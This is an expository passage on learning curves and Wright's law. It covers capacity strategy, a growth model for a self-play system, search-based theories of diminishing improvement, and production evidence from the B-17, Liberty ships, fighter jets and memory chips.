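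The aggressive firm's costs fell with experience, as intended, and by the end its unit costs were only 42% of its rival's. But it lost money because it had built factories for a rate of growth that the market could not sustain.

In slower markets, the forecasts were accurate enough for the aggressive strategy to succeed, but only if each firm knew its rival's plans for new capacity. When firms looked only at capacity already in operation, the strategy lost in every market tested, including one where sales took 20 years to peak.

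The simulations assume that firms extrapolate and don't know in advance where the market will saturate. Better forecasting would help the aggressive firm, as would follow-on products that could use the idle factories. But people who managed a similar simulated market in experiments also missed the peak, even after considerable practice. The pattern resembles the price wars in televisions, calculators and video recorders. But aggressive expansion seems to have brought lasting advantages in synthetic fibres, bulk chemicals and disposable diapers, which customers buy repeatedly.

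### A system that makes its own experience

Some systems need no customers to gain experience. A program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself produces its own, and the more efficiently it runs, the more games it can play. Let C be its computing power, which is fixed, and let A be the number of games it can play per unit of computing. It then gains C × A games of experience a year. If A follows Wright's law, so that A = E^b/a,

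dE/dt = (C/a) × E^b

This is the loop equation with ε equal to 1. The same equation describes a factory with a fixed yearly budget, which can make twice as many units when the unit cost halves. Setting ε to 1 in the earlier formula gives r = 2 − 1/b, which exceeds 1 only if b exceeds 1. Growth is therefore hyperbolic only if the learning rate is above 50%.

| Learning rate | b | r | Efficiency over time | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
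|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | −11.5 | as t^0.08 | about 5,800 |
| 20% | 0.32 | −1.1 | as t^0.47 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.6 | as t^2.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | exponential | 1 |
| 60% | 1.32 | 1.2 | hyperbolic | 0.84 |

The range of 5% to 40% that Way and colleagues cite lies entirely below that threshold, so a system that learned at a typical industrial rate would slow down. At 20%, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the last. At 40%, the slowing would be too mild to notice for several doublings. If the industrial estimates are biased upward, true rates of learning by doing are even further below the threshold.

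The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The exponent b stays constant, with no plateau and no forgetting.
- Every unit of experience teaches as much as any other, whether a weak or a strong version of the system produced it.
- Greater efficiency speeds up the whole process of gaining experience. If some step, such as a physical experiment or a human judgement, takes a fixed time, growth cannot stay hyperbolic.
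- Computing power is fixed, and efficiency does not improve for outside reasons.

Relaxing the last assumption helps the system, but growth in computing power does not by itself change the threshold. This growth has the same role as z in Nordhaus's model. If computing power grows by 30% a year and the learning rate is 20%, efficiency rises by about 14% a year, compared with 10% if the system's own gains did not speed up its learning.

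The threshold moves if greater efficiency also leads to more computing power, for example because a better system earns more money, which its owner spends on chips. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the available computing power, experience accumulates four times as fast and ε is 2. Growth then becomes hyperbolic at any learning rate above about 29%, which is within the usual industrial range. Whether either threshold applies to real AI systems depends on how closely their learning resembles Wright's law, but the result is clearly sensitive to how the owner uses the gains.

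## Theories of why improvement slows as experience grows

The calculations so far use an assumed, fixed value for the learning exponent b. Several researchers have tried to derive b from how firms find improvements. Their theories offer reasons why gains shrink with experience, and some, unlike Wright's law, imply that gains eventually stop.

### Random search

*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) models improvement as trial and error. A firm tries variants of its production process, picked at random from a fixed set, and keeps the cheapest one it has found. Later variants are no better on average than earlier ones, so cost falls only because the firm has tried more of them.

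In the simplest case, a variant's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the best cost so far is c, the next variant has a chance c of beating it, and a success halves the cost on average. Once the cost has halved, the firm needs twice as many trials, on average, to find the next improvement. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) rederive Muth's result and find an average cost of 1/(1 + n) after n trials. This soon approaches a power law with an exponent of 1, or a learning rate of 50%, which is faster than almost any industry learns.

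Improvement is slower if cheap variants are rarer. Suppose the chance that a trial costs less than x is x³, so that one variant in 8 costs less than 0.5 and one in 1,000 costs less than 0.1. Among n trials, about n × x³ will cost less than x. The best of them typically lies near the value of x at which this number is 1:

n × x³ = 1, so x = n^(−1/3)

The exponent is 1/3 and the learning rate about 21%. More generally, if the chance is x^γ, the exponent is 1/γ.

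The exact averages fall a little more slowly at first. The best cost averages 0.75 after one trial, 0.64 after two, 0.53 after four and 0.43 after eight, so the first three doublings save 14%, 17% and 19%. Muth lists this kind of slow start among the features of real learning curves that his theory accommodates.

He also complained that some earlier theories "assume precisely what they attempt to explain". His own theory only partly avoids this problem. Many different cost distributions produce a power law, as long as they extend down to zero, but nothing in the theory determines γ. The example gives a realistic learning rate because it sets γ to 3, a convenient choice. The theory also yields Wright's law only if the number of trials rises in proportion to output. McNerney and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about the best measure of innovative effort, and that research spending,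 investment or time might work as well as cumulative output.

Records of attempted improvements would be a good test of the theory that firms improve by random search. If trials are random, the chance that the nth trial is the best so far is 1/n, whatever the distribution of costs, so a firm should have about 7.5 successes in its first 1,000 trials and only 2.3 more in the next 9,000. If engineers' proposals kept succeeding at the same rate year after year, the theory would be wrong about how firms improve, even if their costs followed a power law.

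### A lowest possible cost

Cost in these examples can fall arbitrarily close to zero, but real products need some minimum of material and energy. Suppose that variants cost between 20 and 100, and that the amount by which their cost exceeds 20 follows the same cubic rule. The table compares this case with one in which variants cost between 0 and 100.

| Trials | Best cost, no floor | Saving from next doubling | Best cost, floor of 20 | Saving from next doubling |
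|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 14% | 80 | 11% |
| 10 | 41 | 20% | 52 | 12% |
| 100 | 19 | 21% | 35 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 21% | 27 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 21% | 23 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 21% | 21.5 | 1.5% |

With the floor, each doubling of trials still removes about a fifth of the avoidable cost, but the avoidable share shrinks, so the total cost levels off. This plateau is easy to miss in advance. An analyst who fitted Wright's law to data from 10 to 1,000 trials would find a learning rate of about 9% and forecast a cost of 14 after 100,000 trials, well below the floor.

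Improvement also stops if the number of variants is finite, since a firm that has tried them all has nothing left to find. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that Muth thought the data on fixed designs showed improvement levelling off and finally stopping.

Economists and psychologists often use a different bounded curve, which Jovanovic (1995) describes. Efficiency q rises towards a maximum c according to

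dq/dt = k × (c − q)

where k is the speed of learning. The gap between q and c halves at regular intervals, so this curve flattens quickly. Under random search with the cubic rule, each halving of the gap takes seven more trials for every one the firm has already made. Long production records could in principle distinguish the two, but the early part of either curve says little about where the limit lies.

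### Production recipes and design complexity

In Muth's model, a firm has a single process to improve. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 1998) models a firm with many connected operations. It calls the complete description of the engineering process behind a product a "recipe". Changing one operation can alter the cost of the operations connected to it, so a cheaper way to cut a part may make the part more expensive to weld. The researchers simulated learning on the shop floor and obtained curves that matched observed ones "for correctly chosen" values of the model's parameters.

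That is fairly weak evidence, because the model has six parameters to choose. A stronger test would be to count the operations and interactions in a real factory and use them to predict its learning curve before looking at its costs.

If each operation has a limited number of versions, there must be a cheapest recipe, and improvement ends there. That limit can be far off, since ten operations with ten versions each allow ten billion recipes. But when operations interact, a firm that changes only one at a time may get stuck much earlier, at a recipe that no single change improves even though a different combination would be cheaper.

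McNerney and colleagues simplified the recipe model until they could solve for the exponent. Their product has n components, and each component affects its own cost and the costs of d − 1 others. A trial has three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component it affects.
3. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise reject them all.

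Cost eventually follows a power law with

b = 1/(γ × d)

where γ now describes how rare cheap versions of a single component are. If γ is 1, each component's cost is equally likely to be anywhere in its range. All d new costs have to be low together, so when the group's cost halves, the chance of beating it falls by a factor of 2^d. A design in which three components must change together thus leads back to the cubic rule and a learning rate of 21%.

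| Components that change together (d) | Exponent (b), with γ = 1 | Learning rate | Increase in trials needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13% | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 times |

The total number of components does not affect the exponent, although a larger number prolongs the slow start. The model also has no plateau, because component costs can fall to zero.

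In most real designs, some components are connected to more components than others. A component can become cheaper when the firm changes it or when the firm changes another component that affects it, and how fast its cost falls depends on the easier of these routes. The component that improves most slowly eventually accounts for most of the total cost. In simulations of products with seven components, cost fell smoothly when four components tied for slowest. When one component was slower than all the others, cost stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. A long period of level costs therefore does not prove that a factory's costs can fall no further.

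McNerney and colleagues propose testing the theory by calculating d for many technologies and comparing it with their learning exponents. The calculation could use the charts engineers already make of which parts of a product affect which others. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a good independent measure of γ, and that d depends on whether the charts show whole systems, such as a car's fuel and electrical systems, or individual parts. Still, if more connected designs did not improve more slowly across a large sample, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

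The indirect evidence is mixed. Basnet and Magee cite an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than computer chips, because of waste heat and the need to match components to each other. The steep learning curve for memory chips fits this argument. But Lafond and colleagues estimated a slightly steeper curve for ammonia, even though the parts of a chemical plant depend heavily on one another. Both estimates span many generations of equipment, so neither cleanly tests a model that assumes a fixed design.

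### Search guided by knowledge

Engineers do not usually choose changes at random. In *How learning by doing is done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) traced 27 problems that affected two new kinds of production machine during their first years in factories. They concluded that using the machines was central to discovering the problems. Once a firm has identified a problem, it can design its next trial to address it.

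Choosing trials better does not necessarily change the exponent. If knowledge makes every trial as good as ten random ones, cost under the cubic rule is 54% lower than it would have been, but each further halving still takes eight times as many trials. To improve the exponent, the firm has to keep getting better at choosing trials. If the value of a trial doubled with each doubling of experience, the exponent would rise from 1/3 to 2/3 and the learning rate from 21% to 37%. If there were a minimum cost, improvement would still level off there, and the firm would reach that point sooner.

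How much knowledge can help depends on the problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, distinguishes problems whose options are independent draws from problems with a hidden structure. If the draws are independent, as in his example of plant breeding by selecting the best of each crop, past results don't help predict untried options. Intelligence is then useful only for remembering what has been tried, and the speed of testing limits progress. If there is a hidden structure, as in his example of protein folding, a clever searcher can predict the results of distant options from those already seen. Cunningham expects AI to speed up discovery mainly on problems with hidden structure. Problems where only similar options have similar results fall in between, and he argues that their calculations are simple enough that more intelligence adds little there too.

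### Young's bounded learning

Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, applied the idea of a limit to whole economies. He argued that production experience cannot raise productivity forever. If it could, technology should have advanced fairly steadily throughout history, because people have always produced things. But for millennia Europeans used a harness that choked their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. Chinese technology advanced rapidly until the mid-thirteenth century and then stagnated until the nineteenth.

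Diminishing returns alone cannot explain such stagnation. If productivity follows a power law in experience with exponent b, and the workforce grows at a steady rate z, productivity eventually grows at b × z/(1 − b). This is Nordhaus's formula with no outside progress and a demand elasticity of 1. With b at 0.32, workforce growth of 0.3% a year would more than double productivity over 600 years. China's population grew enormously during its centuries of stagnation, so Young concluded that learning must be bounded.

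In his model, each invention has a finite potential for improvement, which experience uses up. Goods are ranked by sophistication, and a good is mature once making it yields no further learning. A good one step beyond the most advanced mature good at first needs about 2.7 times as much labour per unit as that good, but after enough learning it needs only 37% as much. Learning in one industry lowers costs in others, but it comes only from making goods that are not yet mature, so it eventually runs out without new inventions.

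Inventions, in turn, are profitable only because people then learn to improve them. James Watt's steam engine of 1765 was useful mainly for pumping water out of mines. It became a general source of power after John Wilkinson's boring mill gave it tightly fitting cylinders and William Murdock's gears let it turn a shaft. In 1869, water still supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing. An inventor who expected the engine to stay as it was in 1765 would have had much less reason to develop it.

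The model has three possible outcomes, depending on the size of the workforce L, the labour R needed to invent one more step, the interest rate ρ and the speed of learning ψ.

- If L/ρ is no more than R, a new good cannot earn back the cost of inventing it. Nobody invents anything and growth is zero, however fast workers learn.
- If the market is very large or invention is very cheap, inventors run ahead of production experience, and growth settles at ψ × L/(2 + ψ × R). A subsidy for invention then only adds to the stock of designs that nobody can yet make at a reasonable cost. Young's example of such a design is Charles Babbage's mechanical computer of about 1832, which required more precise engineering than British craftsmen could achieve.
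- Between these extremes, faster learning and cheaper invention both raise growth.

Young's model describes where learning ends and doesn't predict b. In it, the cost of a good falls exponentially as the economy learns, then abruptly stops falling. A product whose cost kept falling for many decades without new processes or research would be evidence against the model. Such a case would be hard to establish, because Young treats deliberate efforts to learn from production as a form of research. Observed plateaus support the model. For example, the British steel-rail record Young cites shows no clear learning in the last 25 of its 50 years. But long stagnation can have other causes, including the loss of earlier producers' know-how.

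### New designs

These theories differ on whether improvement within a fixed design ever stops, but in all of them it slows, and a change of design can restart it. For example, the factory with a floor of 20 has reached a cost of 23 after 10,000 trials. It could switch to a new design whose variants cost between 10 and 100, again following the cubic rule. The first variant would cost 78 on average, more than three times as much as the old process. A firm that judged the new design by its first few trials would abandon it, but the design catches up after about 220 trials and reaches a cost of 14 after 10,000.

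Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, distinguished applied research, which searches a given set of possibilities, from basic research, which replaces the set with a better one. If a society keeps both kinds of research at constant levels, technology eventually advances at the pace of basic knowledge. More applied research narrows the gap between what is known and what is in use, but does not permanently speed up progress.

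Basnet and Magee emphasize that Wright's original curve concerned the manufacture of particular airplane designs, whereas Moore's law describes a succession of new chips. They cite 28 fields in which successive designs improved exponentially with time, at rates from 3% to 65% a year. In their model, inventors make new ideas by combining existing ones. If every idea is used in one attempted combination per period and a quarter of the attempts succeed, the stock of ideas grows by 12.5% per period. This growth continues only while untried combinations remain, so the model relies on science to supply new basic ideas.

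The search for new designs may slow down. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modelled researchers as sampling from distributions of possible technologies, much as Muth's firm samples production methods. He wanted to explain why research employment in the United States had grown fast while patents per researcher fell and productivity growth in manufacturing did not increase. If good designs become rarer as technology advances, finding them at a steady rate takes more and more research.

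## Production records from aircraft and Liberty ships

Most of these theories describe a maker that keeps producing one design. Aircraft factories and shipyards came close to that in the 1930s and 1940s, and economists still cite their records as the classic evidence for learning by doing. Later archival research has raised doubts about how much of the improvement came from experience.

### Wright's airplanes

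Wright wanted to predict what the Nth airplane of a model would cost. According to Mishina, car factories and the dream of a family airplane apparently inspired him. Even after years of gathering data, he had fewer than 150 airplanes in one series and fewer than 40 in another. *Learning and Forgetting in the Jet Fighter Aircraft Industry* (Bongers 2017) describes the fall in labour per airplane as an 80% curve, or a learning rate of 20% per doubling of cumulative output. Output doubles only about seven times over 150 aircraft, so these data could not show whether the same rate would hold for thousands.

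Mishina doubts that Wright had much choice about using an airplane's place in the production sequence instead of the rate of output. Airplanes took so long to build, and factories sold so few, that a monthly rate would have been hard to measure. Wright may not have cared which measure he used. Later writers built a theory of experience on this largely practical decision.

Wright also plotted the components of cost separately, and material costs fell more slowly than labour costs. The total therefore cannot follow Wright's law exactly, even if each component does. Suppose the first airplane needs $60,000 of labour, with a learning rate of 20%, and $40,000 of materials, with a learning rate of 5%. The first doubling of experience lowers the total by 14%, the eighth by 10% and the eleventh by 8%, because materials make up a growing share of the cost.

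### Wartime airframes

The economist Armen Alchian began studying learning curves in 1948, while estimating the costs of alternative weapon systems for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US military. He concluded from production data that it would be a serious mistake to relate cost to the rate of output and ignore the quantity already produced. He finished his paper, *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, by 1949, but it was not published until 1963 because the data were classified (Alchian, 1963). It covers bombers, fighters, trainers and transports from 22 wartime factories, and mainly examines how far forecasts from a fitted curve differ from the labour the factories later used.

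A learning curve can fit past data well and still forecast poorly. A 2008 study by Fox and colleagues, quoted in Johnstone's *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (2022), found that forecasts of labour hours were unreliable even when one factory made an almost identical product in large lots, with no interruptions or design changes.

A small error in the learning rate also causes a larger forecast error the further the curve is extended. If an analyst extends a 20% learning rate from the 100th aircraft to the 1,000th, but the true rate over that stretch is 15%, the last aircraft will need 22% more labour than forecast. In *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, Asher (1956) questioned whether the curve is straight on logarithmic axes.

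One of Alchian's 22 factories was Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which made the B-17 bomber. Mishina reports that the five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, roughly 71 years of work for one person. By August 1944 the average was 15,316 hours. A standard regression gives a learning rate of 27.9%. The price the government paid fell only 40%, from about $242,000 at the start of large-scale production to about $145,000 at the end. Materials made up most of an airplane's total cost, and Boeing was also delivering a better airplane by the end.

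Monthly output at the plant rose from 5 aircraft to a peak of 362 in March 1944, so scale could explain much of the gain. The end of the run gives this view some support. In December 1944 the plant delivered only 100 aircraft, and each took 21,357 hours, 39% more than in August. Wright's law would have predicted a further fall, since experience had kept growing. However, Boeing was converting the plant to the larger B-29 at the time, which may also have raised hours. According to Bongers, Mishina concluded that most of the gain came from improvements to the production system. Those improvements count as learning by doing only if managers discovered them by running the line.

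### The Liberty ship programme

The Liberty ship was a standard cargo vessel that the US government ordered during the Second World War. According to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999), sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, the largest production run of any single class of ship. All but 119 were the same cargo model.

Shipyards had traditionally assembled a hull piece by piece on the ways, the berths from which ships are launched. In the Liberty yards, workers welded large sections together further inland, and cranes lifted the sections onto the hull. The first ships usually took more than six months from keel laying to delivery, but by late 1943 a ship took about 30 days.

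An earlier draft of the same paper, Thompson (1997), gives figures for the four largest yards.

| Yard | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, best ship | Labour hours, last ship | Days, first ship | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735,000 | 406,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 302,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 | 412,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
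| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 294,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

As with the B-17, the last unit took more labour than the best one. At Oregon, the last Liberty ship took 80% more. Forgetting may explain this, although Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimates that it may have been zero in these yards. Another possible reason is that yards began to build other types of ship. Also as with the B-17, cost fell by a smaller percentage than labour. At Calship, the California Shipbuilding Corporation in Los Angeles, hours fell by 73% from the first ship to the last, but cost fell by only 29%, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million.

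Allen Searle published the first learning estimates in 1945. Across ten yards, average hours per ship fell from an index of 100 in December 1941 to 45 three years later. Output per hour rose by 122%. Bongers gives this as roughly 40% a year, which is the total divided by three; the compound rate is about 30%. At individual yards, Searle found learning rates between 12% and 24%.

In 1965 Leonard Rapping tried to separate the effect of experience from other causes. Using data from 15 yards, he related each yard's deliveries to its labour hours, its experience and, as a measure of capital, the number of shipways it had in operation. The exponent on experience averaged 0.23, so each doubling of experience was associated with about 17% more output from the same labour and shipways. Adding calendar time to the model made little difference.

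Rapping urged "extreme caution" in interpreting the results, but few later writers repeated this warning. In 1993, the economist Robert Lucas called the Liberty data the best evidence he knew on productivity change on the job and praised "the cleanness of the experiment".

### Counting the capital

Rapping measured a yard's capital by its number of ways, which barely changed once the yard was complete, so capital looked almost constant. Thompson found records in the National Archives showing that Calship's capital had grown a great deal. The yard's two initial authorizations, for $9.1 million, were only a third of what the government eventually approved. In January 1942, after Calship had laid 19 keels, the government approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication and automatic welding. In June, after 50 keels, it approved another $1.9 million, mainly for cranes that could lift larger sections.

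Experience and investment rose together, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms. When Thompson estimated Rapping's equation for Calship, the exponent on experience was 0.30. When he replaced experience with cumulative investment, the exponent was 0.34. With results this similar, the effects of experience and investment are hard to separate using this equation.

The new cranes may have been a product of experience, since managers could have learned which equipment they lacked by building ships. Thompson argues against this by comparing the dates of investments and orders. Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on 16 January 1942, the same day as the prefabrication money, and a contract for 60 more on 16 June, the same day as the money for cranes. The attack on Pearl Harbor and heavy losses to torpedoes had prompted the orders. The dates are good evidence that war determined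 when Calship received money and how much, but weaker evidence about what the yard chose to buy. Thompson mentions in the notes that an admiral, Howard Vickery, went from yard to yard telling each one what others were doing better, and often suggested the investments himself.

The 1997 draft then divides the fall in labour hours among its causes and concludes that the exercise "has left no room for learning by doing". Capital accounts for by far the largest share after the first year, and on average only about 5% of the fall remains unexplained. Two of the choices behind this result greatly reduce the share that could be attributed to learning.

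The first concerns the earliest ships, which Calship built while the yard was still under construction. Conditions at such yards were poor. In January 1942 the yard at South Portland, Maine, had four ships in progress but only three of its seven planned cranes working. Thompson therefore attributes the whole 45% fall in hours over Calship's first 20 ships to the completion of the yard. But learning curves are steepest at the start, and a learning rate of 13%, which is within Searle's range, would produce the same fall. The early record is compatible with either explanation or a mixture of the two.

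Thompson also had to guess how quickly the yard turned approved money into working equipment. To reduce the effect of errors in those guesses, he estimated the effect of capital from the part of its growth that experience and the date could predict. This method is valid only if experience has no other effect on labour hours, which is the point in dispute. If the yard did learn, the method would attribute some of the effect of learning to capital. The estimated effect of capital is suspiciously large, implying that doubling capital with employment unchanged would cut hours per ship by about two thirds.

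The published version, Thompson (2001), makes the more moderate claim that estimates of the learning rate are sensitive to whether they include the new capital data. Searle's 12% to 24% is therefore probably too high as a measure of learning alone, but the Calship records do not justify replacing it with zero.

### Fractured hulls

Lucas's clean experiment also required every ship to be as good as the last. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered fractures serious enough to sink or endanger them, and another 291 had suffered fractures that could become so. Together they made up about 15% of the fleet. (The most famous fracture of the time, in which the *Schenectady* split in two at its dock in January 1943, is often counted among them, but UNC Charlotte describes the ship's yard as a builder of T2 tankers.)

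Design faults were among the causes, but speed also contributed. Yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders filled joints with loose pieces of metal and covered them with a thin weld. In early 1942 the American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, told yards that early completion mattered more than full durability.

Thompson compared the labour used to build each of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships with whether the ship later fractured. Among ships begun before May 1943, the predicted chance of a fracture during two and a half years of service rose from almost zero for a ship that took 1.25 million direct labour hours to nearly one third for a ship that took 350,000. Design changes that spring lowered the chance for the fastest-built ships to about one tenth. The relationship held when he controlled for the date of construction and the ship's place in the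 production sequence.

To estimate how much of the yard's productivity gain came from lower quality, he converted fractures into hours of labour. He assumed that a serious fracture required 150,000 hours of repairs and kept the ship out of service for two months, and that a lesser one required 50,000 hours and one month. On those assumptions, the expected loss from fractures never exceeded 3% of the labour used to build the first ship. After the design changes, falling quality accounted for less than 0.5% of the measured gain. The assumptions put no value on the lives at risk, but they imply only a small correction to the learning curve. Capital is a far more serious problem for the early estimates.

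### Horndal and the question of effort

That problem should not arise at a plant with little new investment. The best-known example is the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where productivity rose for years although the owners added little equipment. Economists call this pattern the Horndal effect, and many have taken it as evidence of learning.

The argument over that interpretation has focused on an American case. In 1973 Paul David described a Horndal effect in the cotton industry of Lowell, Massachusetts, between 1834 and 1856, and attributed it to learning. William Lazonick and Thomas Brush re-examined the evidence in 1985 and concluded, according to Thompson's summary, that much of the productivity growth may have come from harder work, which managers could demand as the workforce became less organized.

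Gains from know-how should survive a change in the balance of power between managers and workers, whereas gains from pressure should shrink if workers regain the ability to resist it. Effort also has a physical limit. Measuring effort would require records of machine speed and the number of machines each worker tended, for example, which data on output and hours do not include. The dispute over Lowell shows that a rise in output per hour with constant equipment is not enough to establish learning, though it does not settle what happened at Horndal.

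### Jet fighters

Recent military aircraft show slower learning than wartime ones. Bongers used US defence budgets to estimate learning curves for three fighters: Boeing's Super Hornet and Lockheed Martin's F-22A and newer F-35A. The estimates use flyaway cost, which is the cost of producing one aircraft, excluding development. When experience is the only explanatory variable, the learning rate is about 14% for the Super Hornet and F-22A and 9% for the F-35A. At those rates, the 100th Super Hornet or F-22A costs about 37% as much as the first, and the 100th F-35A about 54%.

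Bongers attributes the difference to the way Lockheed Martin builds the F-35. Its factory in Fort Worth, Texas, assembles the F-35A alongside two other versions, one for short take-off and vertical landing and one for aircraft carriers. The company designed all three around a common airframe to save on development. If the versions differ too much, workers who switch between them may learn less about each. Bongers cites a similar case at McDonnell Douglas, where the cost of building the DC-9 rose sharply when the company mixed it with a related airliner, the MD-80, on one production line.

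The estimates themselves are fragile, as becomes clear when Bongers allows for the passing of time and the number of aircraft ordered each year.

| Aircraft | Aircraft in the data | Learning rate, experience only | With calendar time added | With time and yearly orders added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Hornet | 554 | 14.0% | 21.4% | 11.3% |
| F-22A | 182 | 14.6% | 15.2% | 29.3% |
| F-35A | 108 | 8.9% | 4.3% (not significant) | Negative |

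The F-35A data cover only eight budget years, 2007 to 2014, which is very little for estimating the effects of three variables that mostly rose together. They also leave out aircraft that other countries bought. The 9% figure describes how cost fell early in the programme, but it is weak evidence that building three versions together slowed learning.

Both figures are below the 20% that Wright found, but they are not directly comparable with it because his figure is for labour, whereas the flyaway cost also includes materials and purchased parts. The B-17 shows how much the two measures can differ.

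### What one producer's record can show

A single producer's records can show how far labour or cost fell and when, which is often enough for a budget. They can also provide evidence against the idea that experience alone determines cost, as the rise in labour hours at the end of the B-17 and Liberty programmes does.

It is much less useful for measuring learning, and a longer record of the same kind does not help. Suppose that hours per ship depend on both experience E and capital K:

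hours = a × E^(−b) × K^(−k)

If capital grows with experience, so that K is proportional to E^c, then hours are proportional to E^(−(b + k × c)). One can estimate only the sum b + k × c from the record, so an apparent exponent of 0.32 could come entirely from learning, entirely from capital, or from any mixture of the two. Harder work and cuts in quality would add terms to the sum if they also grew with experience.

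Comparing producers can separate the effects of capital and experience, because some have more capital than others at the same level of experience. Among seven Liberty yards in Thompson's draft, the four with above-average productivity had cranes that could lift 41 tons per way, compared with 27 tons at the other three. But Bethlehem-Fairfield, which had spent the most per way on machinery, was among the less productive yards. Yards also copied each other, which complicates the comparison. Bongers notes that Rebecca Thornton and Peter Thompson found that copying contributed more to productivity growth than a yard's own learning did, while Linda Argote and colleagues had found little sign of it. If copying was important, a yard's own output is a poor measure of the experience it drew on.

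Experience can also lower cost indirectly, by attracting investment. Thompson cites a study by Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen of more than a thousand products at a specialty chemicals company. They traced most of the differences in learning rates to research on production processes. The company did more of this research on products it had already made in large quantities, because it expected to sell more of them. Calship's delivery record similarly helped it win contracts and equipment. In both cases past production led to further improvement only because someone decided to pay for it. To the extent that such spending explains a learning curve, the curve's slope measures the return on money and equipment from outside the production process, rather than how well an organization improves itself by working.

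## Data from inside semiconductor and car plants

Later studies of chip and car manufacturing had finer data than the shipyard studies. Hours and output for a whole shipyard cannot show which changes saved labour or who found them. Chip makers count how many of their chips work, and one car plant recorded faults at hundreds of points on its assembly line for a year. These records make it easier to tell whether improvement follows automatically from production, where a firm keeps what it has learned, and how much of that helps with the next product.

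### Yield

A chip factory makes chips on thin slices of silicon called wafers, each holding dozens to thousands of identical chips. In the mid-1990s a wafer went through hundreds of operations, and the smallest features on a chip were about 1/300 the width of a human hair, so a stray particle could ruin the chip. Yield is the share of chips that work. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) distinguishes line yield, the share of wafers that survive the process, from die yield, the share of chips on those wafers that pass the final tests.

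Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work, so the working chips have to cover the cost of the faulty ones. If W is the cost of processing a wafer, x the number of chips on it and y the die yield, then

cost per working chip = W/(x × y)

At a yield of 80%, each working chip costs 25% more than it would if every chip worked.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's life, and that the share can fall below 10% once the maker has enough experience. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% divides the unit cost by nine. The paper cites an OECD estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making 64-kilobit memory chips in 1982.

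At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls to a ninth of its starting level after about ten doublings of experience. After that, better yield can lower the cost by at most another 10%, because yield cannot exceed 100%. Any further large saving has to come from a new process or design.

Until a producer gets near that limit, low yields are expensive. Appleyard and colleagues estimated the cost for eight processes that made 4-megabit memory chips, assuming each wafer cost $1,000 to process. If every chip had worked, each would have cost about $15. At one early producer, poor yields added almost $14 to the cost of a chip compared with the best producer in the sample. Another process had such low yields at the start that the difference was $1,466 per chip. The gaps narrowed over time, but some remained after three years.

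### Learning from rivals

Irwin and Klenow examined quarterly shipments of memory chips by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The chips belonged to seven generations, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. Since the firms' costs were not public, Irwin and Klenow inferred them from the market price and each firm's market share. They assumed that a firm with a large share holds back output to keep the price up, and so earns a larger margin. With their assumed demand elasticity of 1.8, a firm with 18% of the market has a marginal cost 10% below the price. (This cost is net of the future savings that the firm expects from the experience it is gaining.)

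To find out whose output a firm learns from, they defined its experience as

E = own output + α × rivals' output at home + γ × rivals' output abroad

where each output is cumulative. If α and γ were zero, firms would learn only from their own production. If both were 1, a rival's chip would teach a firm as much as one of its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a firm learned about three times as much from its own chip as from a rival's. It made no clear difference whether the rival was in the same country.

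Rivals still contributed most of a typical firm's experience, because together they made far more chips. A firm that had made a tenth of the world's output would have 10 units of experience from its own chips and about 27 from other firms' chips. The data do not show how knowledge spread between firms. Engineers may have changed jobs or talked to engineers at other firms, and firms may have shared knowledge in joint ventures. However, Irwin and Klenow could not establish that joint-venture partners learned more from each other than other firms did.

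The learning rate averaged 20%, but some of the individual estimates change a great deal when the model includes a time trend.

| Chip | Learning rate | Learning rate with time trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K (5-volt version) | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |

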